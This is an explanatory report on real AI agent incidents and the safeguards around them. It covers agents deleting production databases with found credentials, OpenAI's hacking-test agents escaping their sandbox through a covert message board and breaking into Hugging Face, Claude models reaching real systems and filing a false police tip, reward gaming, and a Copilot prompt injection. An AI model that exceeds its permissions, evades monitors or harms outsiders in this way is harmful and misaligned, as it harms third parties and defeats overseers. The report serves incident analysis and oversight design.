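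Crane says he created the token to add and remove web addresses, and that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by action, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, staff member Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including some for a single project and environment, but that Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

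Railway's account contradicts Crane's about environments but mostly not about actions, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists work in different places but allow the same actions there. Crane presumably needed to manage the web addresses of his live service, so even a token limited to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database. In that case, Railway's narrower option was still too broad for the job.

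The accounts also differ about the backups. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway has since changed its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did through its website. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

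### Is it user error or organisational failure?

Amazon's explanation and its critics' can both be true. Someone set up the role wrongly, which was a user error. The company also allowed a single wrong setting to let an agent take down a live service, which was an organisational failure. The NTSB similarly faulted both the operator and Uber for the Tempe crash. Amazon's remedy also suggests an organisational failure, since mandatory peer review changes how the company works, not just how one engineer behaves.

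Amazon's best argument is that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. *9 seconds*, a newsletter post by the former financial regulator mhsu2112, makes a similar point about PocketOS, that the power to delete the database existed before the agent used it. These arguments show that AI wasn't necessary for either loss, but it may still have contributed. An engineer with a credentials problem in a test system would be unlikely to look for someone's token and use it to delete a volume. To settle the question for Kiro, Amazon would have to compare how many destructive changes engineers and agents with the same role make per thousand tasks.

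"User error" is a more persuasive explanation when one person makes all the choices. Fortune (2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to update a website. Because of a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, the agent treated the live system as safe to delete and erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

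Several organisations could have prevented or limited the loss at PocketOS. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere. Railway could have delayed the deletion. Crane and Cooper each described mainly the precautions that others had missed. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

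### Narrow credentials and separate systems

Applying least privilege to credentials means limiting each one to its task and letting it expire. Either limit could have saved PocketOS's database. The agent could not have deleted it with a token that could only change web addresses, or with one that had expired when Crane finished with it.

Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the user's computer. The connection limits only agents that use it. An agent that finds an old, broad token can still send commands straight to Railway's API, as the one at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the connection has a fixed set of tools is therefore too strong.

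Narrow credentials also take time to set up, because someone has to work out what access each task needs. If they grant too little, the agent stops partway through. People then have a good reason to create one broad token and reuse it.

Separating test systems from live ones also limits the damage, because the agent can make mistakes where they don't matter. SaaStr had no separation. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent found a token that worked on both the staging and live systems. Separate systems therefore need separate credentials, and the live credentials must be stored where the agent cannot read them.

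Confining an agent to a test system makes some work harder. Test data may lack the unusual cases that cause trouble in real use, and the agent cannot repair a live system. AWS wanted Kiro to change a system that customers were using, which Kiro could not have done from a test system.

### Approval gates for irreversible actions

If an agent must have access to a live system, an approval gate can hold back its most dangerous actions. The gate has to be outside the agent. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction that nothing in Replit's software enforced. PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, are "advisory, not enforcing". A gate in the database or the API works even if the model ignores every instruction.

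It also matters who gives the approval. When Kiro asks for authorisation, the request presumably goes to the engineer who assigned the task and wants it finished, whereas peer review brings in someone else. The confirmation also has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use. Crane proposed that a person should have to confirm any destructive action by typing the volume's name, or by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent that knows the name can type it too, and email is also weak if the agent can read the inbox.

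People who get too many approval requests can start approving them by habit, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Another solution is to make more actions reversible, as Railway does by delaying deletions for 48 hours. This requires no approval, and its main drawbacks are the extra storage and some inconvenience to customers who want data gone immediately. But 48 hours is short. The PocketOS agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon. A company that closed for the weekend might not have discovered the problem until Monday, when it would have had to rely on backups.

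### Limits, backups and other agents

Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can use or do in a given time. They work well against repeated errors, such as Knight Capital's four million trades, and against surprise bills. The Register reports that Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, on top of a plan that cost $25 a month. He didn't mind, but with a fixed limit he would have been asked first. Crane complained that Railway had no rate limit on destructive commands, but an ordinary limit wouldn't have helped him, because the agent did the damage with a single command.

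Backups limit the damage when all other safeguards have failed, provided that the agent's credentials cannot delete them, they are recent, and someone knows how to restore them. PocketOS had an off-site copy that the agent could not delete, but it was three months old. SaaStr had a working backup but almost didn't use it, because it got its recovery advice from the agent that had deleted the data.

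A backup with the same provider may not be enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a case that didn't involve AI, in which Google's cloud service deleted everything a $124 billion fund stored there. Copies in more than one region didn't protect the fund, but a backup with another company did. The same newsletter reports that in May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google blocked the hosting company Railway's account, which took Railway offline.

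The last control concerns what an agent passes to other agents. Suppose the insurer has one agent that reads customers' documents and another that makes payments. The first cannot pay anyone, but if the second obeys whatever it receives, a fraudster could obtain money by hiding an instruction in a receipt that the first agent reads and passes on. Ezell and colleagues describe a real weakness of this kind in a single agent, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential information, and Microsoft then fixed the problem.

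The insurer could let the reading agent pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the claim number, amount and date. The reading agent should never pass on credentials, and the payment agent should itself check the amount against the policy. Limiting the fields would lose some useful detail, such as a customer's note that their bank account had changed.

Such rules are easier to enforce inside one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms, and the open internet. An organisation that governs every agent can change any of them. On a shared platform it depends on rules that others have agreed to, and on the open internet there may be no common rules. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents each involved one agent, so they provide no evidence of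 how well these limits work.

### What one error in 10,000 means

The insurer's agent cannot yet delete anything. Suppose the insurer now lets it delete duplicate claim files, because some customers submit the same form twice. About 40 of the 2,000 claims it handles each day are duplicates. The agent mistakenly deletes a genuine file in one of every 10,000 claims.

An agent that does 2,000 tasks a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes one destructive error every five days on average. If a reviewer checks each deletion and catches half of the mistakes, this falls to one every ten days.

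| Arrangement | Genuine files deleted | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes files by itself | One every 5 days | 99.8% | None |
| A reviewer catches half the mistakes | One every 10 days | 95% | 40 deletions to check |
| The agent has no delete permission | None by this route | 0% | 40 duplicates for staff to deal with |

The third column assumes that errors are independent. Over 30 days the agent alone would make six errors on average, so the chance of making none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.2%. With the reviewer, three get through on average, and the chance of none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The reviewer halves the losses, but the insurer still has about a 95% chance of losing at least one file in those 30 days. To reduce losses to one every 500 days, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of the errors.

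Removing the agent's permission to delete files is much more effective, but the insurer then loses the help it wanted. If each duplicate takes five minutes, staff spend more than three hours a day clearing 40 of them. The agent could save them time by listing suspected duplicates, but if staff delete everything on the list without checking, the same genuine files will disappear. An agent that can still overwrite files can also destroy their contents without deleting them.

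A better compromise for this job would be for the agent to move duplicates to an archive that it cannot empty, where they stay for a year. It would still misplace a genuine claim every five days, but staff could get it back when the customer complained. The insurer would keep nearly all of the time saved, but it would need more storage and would hold personal data for longer. This wouldn't work for an agent whose whole purpose is to erase expired records, so the insurer would then have to depend on delays, backups and review.

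However, errors may not be independent. After a software update, the agent might mistake every claim from one storm for a duplicate and delete hundreds in a morning. The average error rate does not measure the risk of such a day. A limit of 60 deletions a day would limit the damage and rarely interfere with normal work.

### The records an investigator needs

Lemkin and Crane both published messages in which their agents admitted breaking the rules. Crane presented his as "the agent on the record". These messages are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because the model writes them afterwards, when questioned by someone who is often angry. The Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although SaaStr had been using it for about nine days. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always match the process that produced the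 action.

They look for causes of three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, and contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it received. What they call cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how it noticed, interpreted, decided or acted, and the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. Applied to PocketOS, their list would help to answer questions like these:

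| Question | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Did the agent take the volume for test data before deleting it? | The model's reasoning and outputs up to the deletion |
| Did Cursor's safeguards check the command? | Logs from the software around the model |
| What rules had the agent received? | The full instructions from Cursor and PocketOS on that day |
| Where did the token come from, and what could it do? | The agent's log of the files it read, and Railway's record of the token's permissions |
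| What did the command remove? | The state of the volume and its backups before and afterwards |
| Would the agent do it again? | The exact model version and settings, so that investigators can rerun the task |

Railway's records alone wouldn't be enough to answer most of these questions. Its API treated the agent's request like one from a person or a script, so a log of the request might identify the token but not who or what was using it. Giving an agent its own identity would make its actions easier to trace.

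Full logs can contain private messages, customers' details and passwords. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask for it. They recommend storing complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer if the agent handles something risky such as financial decisions. At the time of their 2025 paper, Anthropic generally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

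Thirty days might be enough after a disaster that everyone notices within minutes, but not for the insurer, whose customer may wait two months before asking what happened to a claim. The insurer would need its own copy of the logs, stored where the agent cannot change them.

Getting the records of an incident may be harder than keeping them. After the PocketOS incident, mhsu2112 used public sources and two AI models, one of them from Anthropic, to produce a trial accident report in the style of the NTSB, with findings marked as provisional. A proper investigator would have needed records from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, and the power to demand them. In the Kiro case, AWS holds nearly all the records. According to TechRadar, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, so outsiders cannot check who configured the role or whether Kiro asked anyone before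 it acted.

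## AI laboratories' reports on their own incidents

AWS never released its internal report on the Kiro interruption. In 2026, two AI developers published far more about their own failures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described how its agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records for similar cases and found several.

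Each company was testing its own models, so it was both developer and deployer, and it chose what to publish. Both accounts contain admissions that a company is unlikely to invent, such as a warning that staff set aside and a batch of records that a search missed. The companies' statements about which safeguards would have worked deserve more caution.

Most of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The tester puts an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated, and asks it to break into a practice target. The tester also switches off some of the safeguards that customers get, to find out what the model can do without them. These tests are awkward to supervise because the agent is meant to attack one target, and staff have to notice when it attacks another.

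### What OpenAI knew, and when

The first sign came in late May 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared service meant for supplying software. The team also saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. The leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July, so the news either never reached them or reached them in a form that meant little to them.

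Stopping in May would probably have interrupted expensive training runs, but telling the security staff would have taken almost no effort. The agents had already broken an explicit restriction, which was reason enough to report it, whether or not anyone foresaw a break-in.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

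The on-call staff had correctly identified the source as agents in a hacking test, which may have reassured them, since such agents are supposed to behave like hackers. They apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before. Stopping the test would have caused fairly little disruption, because no customers depended on it and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that later did most of the damage. The company would have lost some computing time and waited longer for its results. OpenAI does not estimate the loss or delay, or say who could have overruled the on-call staff.

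The agents kept using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken it over. This time they took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to the company that makes the software, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking tests.

The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had seized an internal system, and it had already accepted the disruption of stopping the tests. Another week's pause would have delayed more results, but it would have given someone time to read the agents' messages to one another. In STAMP's terms, the people in charge had a wrong process model. They repaired the compromised server, but the agents that had compromised it still had the same tasks and the same reasons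 to look for another way out. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

Agents regained internet access early on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

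OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems on 19 July. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were probably the intruders.

### How much of this is hindsight?

The May observation and the June alert are easier to recognise as warnings in hindsight than they were for the responders, who saw them among whatever else was happening that week. An outsider can't fairly judge the advice of 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. If there were hundreds, letting the test continue may have been a reasonable decision under the rules of the time.

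The restart is harder to excuse, even allowing for hindsight, because by then the evidence was strong and the tests had already stopped. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

The design of the test also contributed. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no legitimate way to finish a task kept looking for other ways. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks without relying on an alert or a decision to stop, but it would have lost the chance to see a stronger model solve one of them.

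### Making a pause the default

OpenAI's new rules mostly cover what happens when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Anyone paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

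Under the new rule, somebody has to justify continuing a test, whereas in June somebody would have had to justify stopping it. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June could not have shown that it was false, because it was true, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The classification therefore matters as much as the time limit. OpenAI is still working out which model behaviours and security signals will count as severe.

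An organisation that decides to pause its AI systems also needs the means to stop them. OpenAI's log lists further intrusions into the company's own systems for almost five hours after the first alert on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building company-wide tools to halt tests by the type of work, the type of agent or the evaluation being run, which would save responders from having to find each copy.

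OpenAI also says it will define decision rights, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected outsiders to be told and approve a restart. A rule on who may approve a restart would have mattered on 7 July. OpenAI recognises the gap over stop authority that Carlucci and colleagues found in the laboratories' safety frameworks, but its published plan does not yet define who has that authority.

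OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked the monitoring against an incident it already understood. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach, investigated it and let the test continue. Faster alerts would have helped in July only if the people who received them had acted differently.

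### When a pause is worth its cost

An invented example shows why the default matters. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and would avert a $10 million loss if the alert is real. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, pausing saves an average of $10 million × *p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than 50,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.5%.

Suppose a responder thinks there is a 2% chance of real trouble. If responders have to justify stopping, this one will let the test run because the alert is probably nothing, and will be right 49 times out of 50. But letting the test run costs $200,000 on average, four times as much as pausing, so a responder who wants to avoid being wrong will make the more expensive choice nearly every time. Under OpenAI's rule, the responder pauses unless someone has shown that the alert is false, even if the responder doubts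 that it is real.

The 0.5% threshold holds only if every pause prevents the loss. If half of all pauses came too late, the threshold would rise to 1%.

False alarms add up as well. The table assumes that one severe alert a year is real and leaves out the cost of investigating.

| Severe alerts a year | What responders do | Cost of pauses | Average loss averted | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
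| 100 | Pause every time | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million gained |
| 400 | Pause every time | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million lost |
| 400 | Correctly clear 300 in time and pause for the rest | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million gained |
| 400 | Clear 300, but half the time the real one is among them | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing gained |

Pausing for every alert stops being worthwhile when there are more than 200 alerts for each real one. The 30-minute investigation can make the rule worthwhile again by removing most of the false alarms, but only if the investigators are careful. Frequent false alarms make careful investigation less likely, because staff who have seen 300 harmless alerts will find it easy to clear the next one. Researchers who keep losing work will also press for a narrower definition of "severe".

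This has happened at Anthropic in a different setting. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag flawed training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. Human reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's word "conclusively" should discourage the same mistake, though a tired responder may still mistake a familiar explanation for a conclusive one.

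The calculation also depends on whose losses the laboratory counts. In July the agents broke into another company's systems. If a laboratory counted only $1 million of a $10 million loss as its own, it would wait until the chance of trouble reached 5%. A written rule can correct for this, because the laboratory sets it before a particular test is at stake.

The insurer with the claims agent couldn't adopt the rule unchanged, since stopping the agent would leave customers waiting for money. But it could hold back only the refusals while someone investigates. A few refusal letters would go out a day late, which is acceptable even if most of the alarms are false.

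### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. That day, staff found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. Staff identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic therefore paused its tests before it knew what had happened, and OpenAI's new rule is meant to produce the same kind of early pause.

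Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. They happened in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was not. Models then gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic told Irregular and two of the organisations on 27 July, and neither organisation had noticed anything. It had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its report.

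Anthropic concluded that it and Irregular could have caught the problem by checking the internet connection before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. It had put a lot of work into monitoring its own coding agents, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the tests had ended. This gap in monitoring was largest for tests run by outside firms.

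### What a large audit can miss

The July review covered 141,006 test runs but was incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found that the review had left out a batch of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records.

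An audit can fail because a reviewer misreads a record or because the record never reaches a reviewer, and more careful reading can help only with the first problem. If the insurer audited every refusal in its claims software but recorded telephone refusals in another system, it could still miss the worst cases. The number of records reviewed is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of how many there should have been.

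Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. If a search had a one-in-five chance of missing each incident, independently of the others, it would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A search that missed half of incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could test its search better by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

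A reviewer can also misinterpret the right record. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values and judgement. It said, mainly on the evidence of the models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they believed everything was part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It found that the models had tended to interpret signs of the real internet in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

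Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has finished. They would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Anthropic says monitors that block actions during the run reliably caught these behaviours. Carlucci and colleagues warned that an agent's explanation can also sway human code reviewers, so a monitor should probably judge the actions before it reads the explanation.

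### The cost of Anthropic's own pauses

Anthropic's August account shows that a laboratory can choose to stop expensive work. After the incidents, the company paused outside firms' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February it had already discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

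These pauses weaken the argument that competition makes any stop impossible, at least for stops lasting days or weeks. They are weaker evidence about urgent stops, because in most of these cases managers planned a pause around a problem they had already acknowledged, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide while they were still unsure.

Anthropic has since automated part of that decision. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, checks for agents that try to leave a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends only one task, not the whole test, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the classifier recognising behaviour that may be new. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to keep internet access off by default, verify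 this before every test, check that each task can be solved and tell the model what is out of bounds.

### The false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed a less serious group of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it briefed the White House and notified each agency.

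In an automated exercise on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form asking for information about the murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

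Those instructions covered only the dangers people had thought of. Restricting the agent's permissions would have been safer, as it would have been in the Replit incident. If the exercise was about reading and navigating pages, the agent did not need to be able to send anything.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic published its account 11 days after finding it. The police said their system had marked the tip as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard against AI agents, and it might not catch another such tip.

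Anthropic reported only that its September search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing as severe as the four break-ins, which does not rule out cases like this. A false tip is far less serious than a break-in by most measures, but this one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. An audit that ranks cases by how badly the model behaved may place those most harmful to outsiders near the bottom.

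Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which did not affect customers' use of Claude (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access is to stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". That condition is an improvement on OpenAI's restart of 7 July because it concerns the agents' behaviour and not just the particular fault that staff had repaired. However, a test without internet access is a poorer guide to how an agent will behave with it.

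Government testers had faced the same trade-off. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in a hacking test, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

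### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

For most of these events, the only public account is the company's own. Both companies have responded by giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it under that agreement.

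OpenAI had the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and said the two groups would publish their own report. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced continuing arrangements with four groups that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
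| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Power to order a stop | None announced | None announced |

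Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's reports. But a company's right to redact a report can matter more than its inability to block it, as METR's report of 5 November showed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact anything from the report that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

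METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had redacted material. This protects readers, because they know that something is missing and whether the findings depend on it. But they must still take the reasoning on trust.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers' progress. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason has some merit, because a report about the dangers of rapid progress could defeat its purpose by helping competitors go faster. But the same reason would justify removing nearly anything informative about how a laboratory works. A second evaluator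 could read the full version in confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the laboratories, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties and says that it shares a building with some laboratory staff. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but the terms don't resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for agencies with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

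The missing batch of transcripts is evidence against Gyges on the narrower question of whether METR makes any difference. Anthropic found the batch because it was preparing records for METR, before the investigation had begun. Staff who have to hand over a complete set of records have a reason to check that it is complete. Outside evaluators can therefore improve the quality of evidence without any power over the company, but somebody inside still has to act on what they find.

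Neither company has announced that an evaluator may order a stop, so that power remains with managers unless a government orders a model withdrawn. Giving it to evaluators carries risks, because they may not know what else depends on a system and would not bear the consequences of a mistaken stop. A smaller power might be enough. OpenAI could let an embedded evaluator raise a severe alert, which would give its own teams 30 minutes to either show that the concern was unfounded or pause the work. An evaluator who had read the agents' messages in early July could have used such a power before the restart.

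## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the hacking test continue. One case can't show how often people in their position make the wrong decision, or whether more time or a clearer alert would have helped. Experimenters can measure both by deciding in advance which outputs are wrong, showing them to many people under different conditions and counting how many errors each group catches.

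### From radar screens to cockpits

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that, although the task had not become harder.

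By the 1990s, computers did much of the monitoring in aircraft. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, and others the same gauges plus a computer that announced problems. When the gauges showed something that the computer failed to announce, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only gauges. Many students with the computer also followed it when the gauges contradicted it.

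In a later experiment, the same researchers traced the missed events to lapses in attention. People who obeyed wrong instructions had ignored the gauges that contradicted them, or believed that the computer's judgement was better than their own. A louder alarm might help someone whose attention has drifted, but not someone who has noticed the contradiction and trusts the computer anyway.

### Errors that reviewers never notice

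Programmers who use AI agents now do similar monitoring. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

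Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven and six people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

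Supervisors also missed errors in office tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

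People may also check less carefully as a system improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter with help from a simulated AI tool that drew boxes around likely targets. As the tool became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter.

### Noticing an error and letting it stand

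To study deference separately, researchers need an error that everyone can see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list of which of its five answers were correct. The suggested mark, 5 out of 10, was plainly wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

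When the student deserved 8, teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the correct mark. Labelling the mark as an AI's increased this gap by about 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the student deserved 2, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore deferred to the AI more than to a colleague only when its mark was too harsh, and most of the error also occurred when they thought a colleague had given the mark.

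Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which teachers rated the AI less able than a human colleague. Whatever the reason, the result is a concern for the insurer with the claims agent, because wrongly refusing a claim is also an unduly harsh decision.

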